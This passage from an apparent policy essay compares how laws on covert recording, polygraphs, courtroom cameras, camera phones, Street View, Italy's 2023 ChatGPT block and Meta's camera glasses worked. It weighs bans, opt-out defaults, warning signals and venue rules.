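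These orders are more precise than a criminal ban, but the agency must pursue them one company at a time. Sellers can also point to customers who may have a lawful reason to monitor a phone, such as parents of a young child or an employer who has told staff about the monitoring. An app designed to stay hidden serves those customers no better than a visible one, which is the best reason to treat the concealment itself as the offence.

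### Who has to agree to a recording

The 1968 Act allows someone to record a conversation secretly if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. States may set stricter rules. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to Reporter's Recording Guide* lists about 11 states that generally require everyone's consent, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Illinois. An employee in New York may secretly tape a manager admitting to unpaid overtime, but an employee in California who taped the same private conversation would usually be breaking the law.

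Supporters of the all-party rule argue that people speak less freely if any listener may be recording them. Supporters of the one-party rule argue that a secret recording is often the only proof a weaker person has against a stronger one, and that people who expect to be prosecuted for recording will not do it. Both effects are real, but no study appears to have measured either one by comparing states. Much of what a study would need to count leaves no trace, such as the candid remarks that people decided not to make. Illinois might offer a partial test, because its rule changed several times in thirty years.

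The Illinois Supreme Court's *People v. Clark* (2014) recounts how the state's eavesdropping law came to cover conversations that were not private. In 1986 the court overturned the eavesdropping conviction of a motorist named Beardsley, who had recorded a police officer during a speeding stop. It held that the statute protected only conversations that the speakers could reasonably believe were private. The legislature responded in 1994 by amending the statute to cover every conversation, whether or not anyone meant it to be private, so recording an argument in the street without everyone's consent became a felony.

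The amendment let prosecutors charge people for recording officials. In 2011 a Chicago jury acquitted Tiawanda Moore, who had recorded two police investigators because she thought they were discouraging her from complaining that an officer had groped her. Annabel Melongo was charged after she taped three phone calls with a supervisor in the court reporters' office and put them on her website. The calls were about an official transcript that recorded her as present at a hearing that, according to other court records, she had not attended. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Illinois Supreme Court strikes down eavesdropping law* cites the *Chicago Tribune*'s report that she spent 20 months in jail. Her trial ended without a verdict.

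Illinois was an extreme case of a wider problem. WITNESS (2019), a group that trains people to document abuses on video, describes wiretap laws as one of the tactics that American police have used against people who film them. In 2012, in *ACLU v. Alvarez*, a federal appeals court found that the American Civil Liberties Union would probably succeed in arguing that Illinois could not apply its statute to open recording of police at work in public.

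In March 2014 the Illinois Supreme Court struck the statute down in two cases on the same day. In one, DeForest Clark had recorded a child-support hearing, at which he said there was no court reporter, and a hallway conversation with the opposing lawyer. The state argued that widespread mobile recorders threatened private conversation, and that a rule covering too much was safer than one covering too little. The judges accepted that privacy was a legitimate aim, but held that the statute violated the First Amendment because it also punished a large amount of recording that invaded nobody's privacy. They pointed out that a person who overheard a remark could write it down and publish it, accurately or not, but would commit a crime by recording it.

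The statute also did not distinguish between open and secret recording. The Illinois Supreme Court explained in *People v. Melongo* (2014) that someone who openly held up a recorder still risked prosecution and had to hope that a court would infer consent. In December 2014 the legislature passed a narrower statute against secretly recording private conversations. Illinois still requires the consent of all parties to such recordings, but its law no longer covers speech that isn't private, such as shouting in the street.

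### Lie detectors at work

The standard polygraph combines a cuff for blood pressure, tubes around the chest for breathing and electrodes on the fingers for sweat. An examiner compares the subject's reactions to different questions and judges whether they are lying. The instruments do measure these reactions, but fear, anger and embarrassment can produce them too.

By the mid-1980s American employers were giving about two million polygraph tests a year, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988). FindLaw puts the figure at four million. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* (1985) cites a claim by the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' trade body, that about 30% of Fortune 500 companies used the tests. Employers mainly wanted to deter theft, which official estimates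 put at $40 billion or $50 billion a year. The committee found that about 70% of the tests were for job applicants, 15% were random checks on staff, and 15% concerned a specific incident.

Screening for rare wrongdoing produces many false accusations even when a test is good. The committee gave the example of a test that is right 95% of the time, and calculated that it would wrongly label 47 innocent people in every 1,000. That result follows if 50 of the 1,000 are lying:

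innocent people labelled liars = 5% of 950 ≈ 47

liars correctly identified = 95% of 50 ≈ 47

About half of those who fail would then be honest. The committee thought the 95% figure was extraordinarily generous, and one of its witnesses calculated that at least 400,000 honest workers a year failed and suffered for it. Some examiners also valued the machine because frightened people confessed. One called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod".

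State bans had already failed to stop employers from using lie detector tests. Twelve states and the District of Columbia prohibited most private employers from asking for a test, but employers could send applicants across a border. At the hearing, a retailer with shops in Maryland and Virginia told the senators that nobody had ever found it in breach of Maryland's law. A Maryland applicant then testified that when he refused a test, the company said it would assign him to a Virginia shop, where he would have to take one. He took the test in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner. This kind of displacement explains why supporters of a ban wanted a national one. The Department of Justice still opposed the bill because it thought the matter belonged to the states.

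The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests. Under strict conditions, an employer may still test someone reasonably suspected of involvement in a particular theft or similar loss. Security firms and drug companies may also test some applicants, according to the workplace notice reproduced in Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*. Federal, state and local governments are exempt. Representative Darden complained in the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* that the government would keep a tool it was taking from private industry. He had a point, especially as the evidence against mass screening applied to government employers too. Federal agencies still used the polygraph to screen applicants decades later, a practice Rutbeck-Goldman (2017) criticizes in *An “Unfair and Cruel Weapon”*.

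Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the Act eliminated 85% of the tests then given. That figure is the sum of the committee's shares for applicants and random checks, so it shows how much testing the law banned. Nobody seems to have counted the tests that employers gave afterwards. The missing count matters less than it does for hidden listening devices, because the person the law protects would have been present at any illegal test.

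Some of the demand for lie detection moved to written tests, which the Act does not cover. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded in 1990 that the ban had boosted "integrity tests", questionnaires with items such as "how honest are you?". It estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used them. FindLaw reports up to five million tests a year by 1990, more than either estimate for polygraphs. In the studies the agency examined, between 73% and 97% of the people who failed were never found to have stolen from their employers. Some of them may have stolen without getting caught, so the true error rate was probably lower.

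The committee also reported seeing no evidence that businesses in states with total bans lost more to dishonest employees than businesses elsewhere. This is somewhat informative, since employers had good reason to present any such evidence they had. But the committee was arguing for its own bill, and employee theft is hard to measure, so a modest difference could have escaped notice.

### Why the bans held where they did

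These bans may have been relatively successful because they dealt with covert acts, which manners cannot restrain. Secrecy is a good reason to ban bugs and spyware, but it also makes the laws harder to enforce. The polygraph ban worked better partly because the test was not covert. Job applicants knew they were being tested, could read the notice that employers had to display, and could sue or complain to the Labor Department.

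The users of lie detectors and hidden listening devices also differed. Employers have addresses, payrolls and lawyers, and a chain with hundreds of shops cannot easily hide a hiring procedure from thousands of applicants. Many employers dropped their opposition once the Senate bill let them keep tests to investigate specific losses. The associations for bankers, restaurants and convenience stores endorsed that bill after opposing the House's stricter version. A jealous husband has no trade association to negotiate for him and no staff to report him. The authorities can act against the firm that sells him an app, but only if the firm is as careless as Fleming's or has assets in the country.

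The laws also differed in how much honest use they prevented. The senators could forbid mass polygraph screening without losing much, because they found no credible study showing that it worked. Banning devices such as a transmitter disguised as an olive also prevented little honest use, since few people needed one. Illinois, by contrast, in effect banned the ordinary use of an ordinary recorder, and the people harmed by that mistake included a woman trying to correct a court record. The exemptions in its statute mostly served law enforcement, so the officials most able to record other people were also the riskiest to record.

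## The same tool under different rules

American states have had different rules on secret recording for decades, but nobody seems to have measured their effects. Better records exist for courtroom cameras, camera phones, Google's street photographs and ChatGPT. In each case, some authorities restricted a tool that others allowed, or one authority changed its rules, so the results can be compared. The places and periods also differed in other ways, which limits how much of any difference in results can be attributed to the rules.

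### Cameras in American state courts

In 1937 the American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, adopted Canon 35, a rule against photographing or broadcasting trials. It was reacting to the publicity around the trial of Bruno Hauptmann, who had kidnapped the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby. The association wrote that cameras and broadcasts would "degrade the court". It extended Canon 35 to television in 1952, and most states adopted essentially the same rule.

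Texas left more to the judge, and in 1962 one admitted television to hearings in the case of Billy Sol Estes, who was accused of swindling. At least 12 cameramen worked in the courtroom, cables ran across the floor, and three microphones stood on the judge's bench. In *Estes v. Texas* (1965) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Estes had not had a fair trial. Four of the five justices in the majority thought televising any criminal trial was inherently unfair. The fifth, John Marshall Harlan, limited his vote to notorious cases like this one and expected the question to return if television became an ordinary part of life.

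In January 1975 a group of television stations asked Florida's highest court to change its version of Canon 35. The judges decided to film one civil and one criminal trial first, if every participant agreed. According to the Supreme Court of Florida's *Petition of Post-Newsweek Stations, Florida, Inc* (1979), they widened the search from one judicial circuit to four but had filmed no trials by the April 1977 deadline. They then allowed broadcasters to film trials for a year from July 1977 without anyone's consent. More than 2,750 people took part in the filmed trials as judges, lawyers, court staff, jurors or witnesses.

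When the year ended, court officials sent questionnaires to everyone except the judges, and 1,349 people (62%) replied. On average, they said that the cameras had disrupted the trial slightly or not at all and made them slightly self-conscious. Jurors and lawyers said the cameras had not affected their ability to judge whether a witness was telling the truth. In a separate survey of circuit judges, 36 reported a positive reaction to the cameras, 29 a negative one and 37 a neutral one. At least 90% of the judges who replied thought that jurors, witnesses and lawyers had done their duty as usual. The judges' association still opposed any change to the rule.

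The Florida court called its survey "non-scientific". The survey had no comparison group from trials without cameras, and it relied on people to notice and admit that a camera had influenced them. Only 44% of witnesses, who had the most reason to be afraid, replied. A 1980 survey in Cleveland was less reassuring. Half the jurors and 54% of the lawyers said that cameras had distracted them.

Some serious harm also doesn't show up in the averages. One prisoner refused to testify on camera because she feared reprisals from other inmates, and the judge held her in contempt. A murder victim's widow asked the courts to keep cameras away from her testimony and lost. In April 1979 the Florida judges decided to admit cameras permanently, but they let trial judges forbid the filming of particular witnesses. The new rules allowed one television camera and one operator, with no extra lighting and no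 filming of the jury.

Two Miami Beach policemen challenged Florida's experiment with televised trials after a jury convicted them of burgling a restaurant. Television had covered the main prosecution witness's testimony but none of the defence case, and stations had broadcast 2 minutes and 55 seconds of the trial. In *Chandler v. Florida* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions and held that the Constitution allowed such experiments. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that nobody had produced data showing that the mere presence of cameras always harmed a trial, but conceded that cameras might change how people behave and "leave no evidence" of it. The strongest objection to the ruling is that it requires defendants to prove a kind of harm that may be impossible to detect.

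By October 1980, 28 states allowed cameras in some of their courts. All 50 state supreme courts now admit them under certain conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts*.

### Federal courts and England

US federal courts have kept cameras out of criminal trials since 1946. From 2011 to 2015 they tried recording civil cases in 14 of the 94 districts, with court staff operating the cameras. The judge and all the parties had to consent. In *Video Recording Courtroom Proceedings in United States District Courts*, Johnson, Krafka and Stienstra (2016) counted 158 recorded proceedings in four years and put the cost to the courts' central office at nearly $990,000.

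In the pilot districts, 72% of the judges who took part in the experiment favoured recording, compared with 7% of those who did not take part. Judges who already liked the idea were more likely to volunteer, so this gap does not prove that experience wins judges over. The 74 judges who answered surveys both before and after the experiment provide better evidence. Six of them moved from opposing cameras to favouring them, and one moved the other way. Overall support in the pilot districts rose from 43% to 49%, which Johnson and colleagues considered too small a change to show that opinion had shifted.

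In March 2016 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, left its rule on cameras unchanged, according to the U.S. Courts website. New Jersey 101.5's *Judges give negative reviews to cameras in courts project* reports that the responsible committee said cameras would probably add to the stress of a trial and in many cases worsen witnesses' behaviour. Only about a third of the judges surveyed in the pilot districts thought recording distracted witnesses to a moderate or great extent. Still, the committee could reasonably reply that a pilot limited to willing parties in civil cases gave little evidence of how cameras would affect a frightened witness in a murder trial.

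The federal judiciary's reasons for opposing courtroom cameras have since changed with the technology. In a June 2026 letter reported in the ABA Journal's *Federal judiciary raises concerns over deepfakes when opposing courtroom cameras*, the Judicial Conference's secretary, Robert Conrad, warned that people could use AI to fabricate court proceedings, harming witnesses and judges. State courts have supplied footage for more than forty years, so they would be the obvious place to look for such fakes. The Senate Judiciary Committee still approved two bills on 18 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cameras in Courtroom Legislation Advanced by Senate Committee* (2026). One would let federal judges admit cameras, and the other would require the Supreme Court to televise its open sessions.

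England has moved more slowly than either. Parliament banned photography in courts in 1925, after photographers with portable cameras had taken pictures such as one of the murderer Hawley Crippen in the dock. *Broadcasting from the Crown Court* (2022), a post by HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts, describes the first broadcast from an English criminal trial court, on 28 July 2022. Approved broadcasters may ask to film a judge passing sentence, but the judge may refuse, and the camera shows nobody else. They broadcast more than 30 sentencings in the first year, according to the UK government's *Over 30 cases broadcast in first year of TV cameras*.

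The English rule would have spared Florida's prisoner and widow from being filmed, but it also keeps viewers from seeing the evidence behind the sentence. Neither country has shown whether cameras change verdicts. Finding out would require judges to admit cameras at random to some comparable trials and not others, and Florida, the federal courts and England all chose their cases in other ways.

### Camera phones

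Saudi Arabia and South Korea both acted against camera phones at about the same time but took opposite approaches. Gizmodo's *Saudi Ministers Move to Lift Cameraphone Ban* dates the start of the Saudi ban to October 2002, while The Week's *No camera phones* dates it to March, evidently of 2004. Offenders risked a large fine or a year in jail, and religious authorities declared in an edict that the phones "spread obscenity".

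In *Camera Phones*, Qusti (2004) found that men and women, young and old, liberal and conservative, were buying camera phones on the black market, even though customs officers and police could confiscate them. Smuggled phones reduced authorised distributors' sales, according to a survey reported by Dawn. The ban did not stop the worst misuse either. According to Gizmodo, the government reinforced it in September 2004 after someone filmed a rape with a camera phone.

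The ban ended in mid-December 2004, a few weeks before Akeel described the local restrictions that replaced it. Arab News (2004) reported that on a Tuesday night dealers received a memo from the Ministry of Trade allowing sales, and that a day later demand was up and prices of the latest models were down.

South Korea let people buy camera phones but from May 2004 required them to make a noise of 60 to 68 decibels, about as loud as conversation, when taking a picture. The rule was still in force in late 2023, long after the Saudi ban had collapsed. It probably lasted because a few large manufacturers could build in the sound at almost no cost and buyers had little reason to smuggle phones. Phones sold in Japan also make the sound, but by industry practice, not by law.

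South Korea kept its rule, but it did not apply to app developers, and by 2012 dozens of silent-camera apps were available (AFP, 2012). Police in Gimhae had arrested a man who used one to take about 500 pictures under women's skirts. Officials asked Samsung, LG, Google and Apple whether they could disable such apps, which would have shifted enforcement from many developers to a few companies. Eleven years later, *8 in 10 favour removing mandatory camera shutter sound* (Park, 2023) reported that the government's anti-corruption commission was still acknowledging criticism that the rule was ineffective and outdated.

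The Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Filming Nuisance* describes a plan to give very small cameras, including ones hidden in pens and tie pins, their own customs code so that officials can track imports. Customs had previously counted them with ordinary digital cameras. The plan sets no maximum lens size, so importers may not know which products it covers.

The United States criminalized voyeuristic photography rather than regulating camera phones. The Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 made it a crime to capture an image of someone's "private area" without consent where that person could reasonably expect privacy. It applies only in places under federal jurisdiction, such as national parks and military bases, so most cases fall under state law.

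Nobody appears to have shown that hidden filming fell in any of these countries. South Korea introduced the shutter sound while camera phones were still spreading, so there is no earlier period of normal use to compare with. Police figures also combine filming by phone with filming by hidden cameras, which never had to make a noise. The rule was meant to deter people from taking pictures that a stranger would hear them take, and nobody can tell how many people it deterred.

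### Google Street View in Germany

Google's Street View shows photographs taken from cars driving along public roads. Google blurs faces and number plates automatically. In Germany the authorities also required Google to let people have their homes blurred before the pictures went online. Residents at first had to request this by letter, and later could use an online form.

In Germany's 20 largest cities, 244,237 of 8,458,084 households (2.89%) objected to Google Street View, according to The Next Web (2010). Peter Schaar, the head of Germany's data protection authority, said in AP's *Google* (2010) that this was a high number and showed that people wanted to decide which data about themselves appeared online. A reader commenting under Google's *How many German households have opted-out of Street View?* (2010) drew the opposite conclusion and asked, "What's all the fuss about?"

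Both read too much into the figure. A household had to know about the scheme, care about it and complete the request by the October deadline, so 2.89% is the minimum share that objected. The other 97% includes people who were pleased, indifferent or unaware. If Google had needed each household's permission instead, most of the cities would probably have been blank, even if people's opinions were the same.

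Google's German Street View pictures went online on 18 November 2010. DW's *Street View in Germany* (2010) reports that Google had hired 200 extra people to deal with the objections, about 1,200 objections each. Blurring a house also made it conspicuous, which drew attention to people who had wanted less of it. According to Techdirt's *Google 'Removes' German Residences From Street View By Request*, vandals who called themselves defenders of transparency threw eggs at some blurred homes and left notes saying that Google was "cool". They did little damage.

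In April 2011, when Street View was operating in 27 countries, Google abandoned its plans to photograph more of Germany. A report from WNYC Studios attributes this to the strength of the opposition, though the cost of checking objections may also have mattered. The requirement meant to make the service acceptable did not keep it growing there. A small minority had objected, but everyone was left with pictures that were not updated for more than a decade.

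Google returned with new pictures in 2023 and again accepted requests to blur homes. Its return doesn't prove that Germans had got used to the idea, as Castro and McQuinn's panic cycle would predict, because Google may have come back when its costs fell. A fair test would divide the number of new objections by the number of households covered and check how many of those households knew they could object. Even then, a lower rate might mean that people had grown tired of objecting.

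### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at the end of March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's personal data to train the system, had not informed them, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy. People could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and guides soon appeared online.

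Economists used the sudden block to estimate how much programmers depended on the chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, in Italy and other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

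Subtracting the change in the other countries removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries alike. The method works only if Italian output would have changed as output elsewhere did without the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found that output in the two groups had been very similar on the working days before it. They estimated that Italian output fell by about half on the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Searches for ways around the block increased, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. One of their measures was the likelihood that someone would publish a finished version of a program in a given hour, which is so rare that a small change in the number can produce a large percentage change.

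Other estimates were less dramatic. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the fall in Italian developers' productivity at 8.7% in the first week. Its authors limited the analysis to that week because more people would probably find a way round the block later. Anyone who did so reduces the measured effect. If a share c of users got round the block and lost nothing, then:

measured fall = (1 − c) × fall among those without access

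If a quarter of users did so, for example, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 11.6% among the rest. Nobody knows the real share. Searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to normal afterwards, but searching for a VPN does not show that someone installed one, and some people already had one.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied a larger group of programmers and found that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did less routine work. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so the studies measure the effect of losing one chatbot while a substitute remained. The ban's first week also ended in the Easter weekend, when people in different countries take different days off. The evidence supports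 a short disruption for some programmers, but the 50% figure doesn't show what a country loses by banning AI.

OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April 2023. By then it had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form for objecting to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. These changes answered several of the authority's complaints, though users could lie about their age. The programming studies, the best-known research on the ban, measured only its harms, and nobody seems to have measured how the changes affected privacy.

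### Trials, defaults, signals and leverage

Florida's experiment shows that a trial period is useful when it has a firm end date and includes people who did not volunteer. The judges refused to let the stations continue filming during the court's review of the results, so cameras could return only if the results justified them. Including people who had not volunteered revealed the problem with vulnerable witnesses. The federal courts ran their pilot for four years but recorded only willing participants, and its results did not settle the disagreement.

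The default matters at least as much as the right to refuse. Florida could not film two trials when every participant had to agree, whereas fewer than one in thirty German households objected to having their houses shown when they had to opt out. Floridians in the 1970s were probably not so much more private than Germans in 2010, although testifying is plainly a more serious matter than having one's house photographed. The default should depend on what happens to people who never respond. An opt-out is defensible for pictures of houses because the intrusion is minor. A witness who could be beaten in prison for her testimony needs a judge to consider the danger beforehand, because asking a broadcaster to remove the film afterwards would be useless.

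A built-in signal such as the Korean shutter sound keeps working only if regulators can also enforce rules on app stores and sellers of other cameras. Otherwise it mostly affects people who meant no harm, such as a parent photographing a sleeping baby.

A temporary ban can win concessions when one company controls the service, wants the market, and can easily meet the demands. OpenAI could write a notice and a form within a month. Google had to handle hundreds of thousands of separate requests in Germany, and after meeting them it stopped expanding there. The Saudi government had nobody to bargain with, since smugglers had no reason to make concessions.

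## Camera glasses in 2013 and in 2026

In February 2013, two years after it stopped photographing Germany's streets, Google began selling Google Glass to developers for $1,500. Glass was a pair of spectacle frames with a tiny display, a microphone and a camera that the wearer could start with a tap or a few spoken words. The American public could buy it at the same price from April 2014. Google closed the programme in January 2015, although no general ban had forced it to. In 2025, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban, sold more than seven million pairs of camera glasses.

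### The reception of Google Glass

Much of the hostility was mockery. *Glass Half Empty* (2016), an essay by the American law professor Jane Bambauer, recalls that people called the wearers "Glassholes" and that a blog collected pictures of white men wearing Glass. A Wired journalist who wore Glass reported that it made people uncomfortable and often angry. A few wearers were attacked in San Francisco, where Bambauer thinks resentment of wealthy newcomers was a motive as well as concern about privacy.

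Some businesses set rules for their own premises. The 5 Point Cafe in Seattle banned Glass before Google had released it. Its owner said that customers wanted to be anonymous there (Big Think's *Seattle Bar Preemptively Bans Google Glass*). The bar had its own security cameras (PhoneArena's *The Seattle bar that banned Glass over "privacy concerns" has security cameras*). Another Seattle restaurant, the Lost Lake Cafe, told a diner to leave when he refused to take off his Glass. It already required customers to get permission before photographing one another, and its owners said they could not easily tell whether the device was in use (ABA Journal's *Restaurant ejects diner who insisted on wearing Google Glass*).

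In May 2013 eight members of Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Larry Page, about Google Glass. They asked how the company would avoid collecting data about people who had not consented, and whether a wearer could use face recognition to look up a stranger. Google soon promised not to approve face recognition apps until it had strong privacy protections, according to *Google Glass and Privacy*, a record kept by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group. In June 2013 data protection authorities from Canada, Australia, Mexico and other countries complained in a joint letter that Google had given most of them no detailed information. They asked to test the device but, like the members of Congress, did not threaten to ban it.

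### Why glasses bothered people more than phones

Phones could already record strangers, and by 2013 many people carried one. EPIC argued that Glass was different because someone filming with a phone has to hold it up, whereas a Glass wearer makes no "overt act" that tells others when recording starts or stops. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a warning from the French data protection authority, also contrasts phones, which film only what their owners point them at, with current glasses, which film everything the wearer looks at.

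A person who seems to be reading a message on a phone may be taking a picture, so the contrast isn't absolute. But bystanders can relax once the phone is in its owner's pocket. They can't ask a man who needs his glasses to put them away, or object every time he looks in their direction. As EPIC observed, people have to behave as though the glasses might be recording even when they are not. Honest wearers therefore come under the same suspicion as voyeurs, and bystanders have no particular moment at which to complain.

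Glass did have one advantage for bystanders because it looked odd. Many of them, and bar staff, could tell that someone was wearing it, though not whether it was recording.

### Bambauer's forecast

Bambauer's essay is set in 2030 and written as a history of the Ruby, a fictional bracelet with seven tiny cameras that record everything around the wearer. The Ruby goes on sale in 2026. It deletes its recordings after a week unless the wearer saves a scene with a spoken command, which also keeps the previous thirty seconds. Consumers distrust it at first but accept it after it captures better cat videos, evidence of crimes and the last good days of dying relatives. A few people are publicly humiliated and nearly everyone feels anxious for a while, but most users are decent enough not to shame others, and the anxiety wears off.

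She drew two lessons from this story. The first was that privacy law should lag behind technology. Bambauer argued that critics of a new device wrongly assume that the old "Pareto frontier" still applies. This is the set of trade-offs where nobody can gain more of one good thing without giving up some of another. The critics think society must choose between recording everything and forgetting everything, when software could keep the useful recordings and discard the rest. For example, an app could hear a scream and call the emergency services, so that the police need not listen to ordinary conversations. She therefore reversed Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of established practices, and would presume in favour of any technology that clearly has some value.

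Her second lesson was about free speech. American courts have let governments restrict recording fairly freely but have strongly protected the publication of recordings. Bambauer thought legislators would do less damage with narrow laws against publishing humiliating material, such as intimate images, than with broad laws against recording.

In a closing note she acknowledged the weakness of the method, calling the essay "self-serving wishful thinking" and saying she expected regulators would never let such a device reach the market.

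Some of the forecast has proved accurate. Wearable cameras became a mass product at about the time she expected. Congress still has not passed the kind of comprehensive privacy law she feared, and European law still causes trouble for the makers, as a footnote in the essay predicted. The hostility of 2026 also fits her forecast, because she expected distrust in the first years and acceptance only by 2030.

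One of the world's largest companies succeeded in selling camera glasses, not the newcomer with nothing to lose that she had predicted. She had guessed that Google was too large and too widely feared to push on against public opinion. The safeguards also differ from those in her story, where users who posted videos mostly blurred the faces of people who had not agreed. Researchers at the University of Sydney (2026) analysed 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026 in which men wearing smart glasses covertly filmed women. The sample does not show how common this is, but these men had an audience, which makes shame a weak restraint.

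The case for delay has also become harder to assess than the essay suggested. Glass disappeared without a law against it, so it is poor evidence that laws stifle inventions, unless Google withdrew it for fear of future regulation, as Bambauer guessed. Waiting has brought benefits. Blind people, for example, can ask their glasses to identify an object or warn them of a hazard. But until there is a law, the manufacturer decides how well to separate the benefits from the harms. And a law against publishing recordings helps only people who find out they were filmed.

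### Seven million pairs and a small white light

Meta and EssilorLuxottica held about 80% of the world smart-glasses market in 2025, according to IT之家's *因隐私问题，荷兰多个组织要求法院叫停Meta智能眼镜销售* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Their glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans, and the built-in signal that they are filming is a blinking white light on the front of the frame (Fortune (2026)).

One problem with the light is tampering. Digitalis, a consultancy citing PC Mag, reported that sellers on Facebook Marketplace, which Meta runs, offered to remove the light for $100. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta released a fix in July 2026, which is supposed to stop the glasses from recording if someone covers or alters the light. Sellers responded with accessories that block the light without triggering the detector, much as app developers silenced Korean camera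 phones.

Even if nobody tampers with the recording light, people may not recognise what it means. The German campaign group HateAid found that 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal, and that 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). HateAid has filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, so it had an interest in the result. But some G7 privacy authorities have similar doubts. They see no comprehensive field tests showing that such lights give the public enough notice, according to a compendium of the authorities' views that CNIL published in June 2026. The compendium also mentions an older proposal that very small devices should broadcast a signal instead.

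Constantin reports that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses that would stay on all the time with the light off. They are the closest thing yet to the Ruby.

In 2013, Google ruled out face recognition until safeguards existed. Meta has proposed a feature that would identify either people connected to the wearer on its platforms or anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Tech Policy Press reports that an internal memo presented the feature partly as help for disabled people, and that the American Foundation for the Blind thinks the glasses help disabled people only by accident. In September 2026, Norway was considering restrictions because of the feature (Hawkins, 2026, *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features*).

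### Place rules spread

In 2013 the rules on where people could wear camera glasses were mostly set by individual bars. On 20 July 2026 New York became the first American state to ban recording eyewear from all of its courts, 1,240 in total. The ban covers any glasses or headwear that can record sound or video, including prescription frames. Visitors must hand them to court officers, and the ban applies to lawyers and staff too. Courts in England and Wales have also banned the glasses.

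British pubs, restaurants, theatres and private clubs have their own bans on camera glasses, according to TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons*, as do some schools. Organisers of DEF CON, a hacker conference, allowed no exceptions to their ban and told people with prescription lenses to bring another pair (Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026)). Several Dutch music venues acted after a man filmed women near the toilets at a Rotterdam festival. In September Hamburg's parliament called for the glasses to be banned on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools.

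These rules are cheap, quick to adopt and easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised. They should work best in courts, where officers can inspect visitors as they come in. Bar staff have to spot the glasses across a crowded room, and most people in HateAid's survey doubted that they could spot them themselves. House rules don't cover filming in the street.

### Lawsuits and the European dispute

The most direct attempt at a capability ban is a court case in Amsterdam. On 26 November 2026 the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, asked a court to halt sales of Meta's glasses in the Netherlands until the company prevents secret filming. They also asked that Meta stop using the recordings to train AI, with penalties of €100,000 a day for each defendant, up to €100 million. Their lawyer said that wearers had filmed people in changing rooms,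 hospitals and hotel rooms.

Meta's lawyer replied that a manufacturer should not be held responsible for every deliberate misuse, that the light warns bystanders, and that the order would amount to a product recall. He denied that Meta unlawfully trains AI on footage from Europe. EssilorLuxottica's lawyer added that buyers could turn to other brands. The company also argued that a ban would be excessive. Meta told the court that the decision belonged to politicians or the regulator (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). In September, the Dutch cabinet saw no reason for a general ban. After examining six models, the privacy regulator advised consumers in November not to buy the glasses, but it does not favour an outright ban. The court should rule by 24 December.

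In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law, and began proceedings against Meta over its advertising. HateAid has filed a complaint seeking a ban on sales of one model in Germany. Meta also faces a class action in the United States.

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common European Union position on the glasses, citing face recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, answered in early December that the glasses' value to medicine and disabled people does not exempt them from EU law, but said she was confident in the existing rules. Soares points out that member states are meanwhile backing changes to the General Data Protection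 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that could make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings.

### Whether existing law is enough

ITIF's position has changed little since 2015. Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, presents the calls for bans as another instance of the panic cycle. She points out that every American state already has laws on recording conversations, that courts restrict phones as well as glasses, and that somebody could livestream from a phone all day without any warning light. She still wants policymakers to act against accessories that defeat the glasses' warning light, as they do against radar jammers and covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. She opposes rules made for one device but supports a comprehensive federal privacy law.

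The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, addressed buyers instead. In *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans*, Klosowski (2026) urged them to consider the risks to privacy and civil liberties before they "strap a dashcam" to their faces. The group's advice appeals to norms and is compatible with Ambrose's on the question of a sales ban.

European regulators also rely mainly on existing law, but they interpret it as placing stricter duties on the companies. In October the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, stated that makers and service providers cannot pass their legal duties on to wearers. Meta's lawyer in Amsterdam put the responsibility on people who misuse the glasses. This disagreement matters because wearers are hard to reach. The GDPR generally exempts purely personal recording but not publication online,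 which is close to the distinction Bambauer wanted. To use the law, a woman filmed by a stranger must learn that the video exists, which HateAid's co-founder Anna-Lena von Hodenberg called the first hurdle, and then find him.

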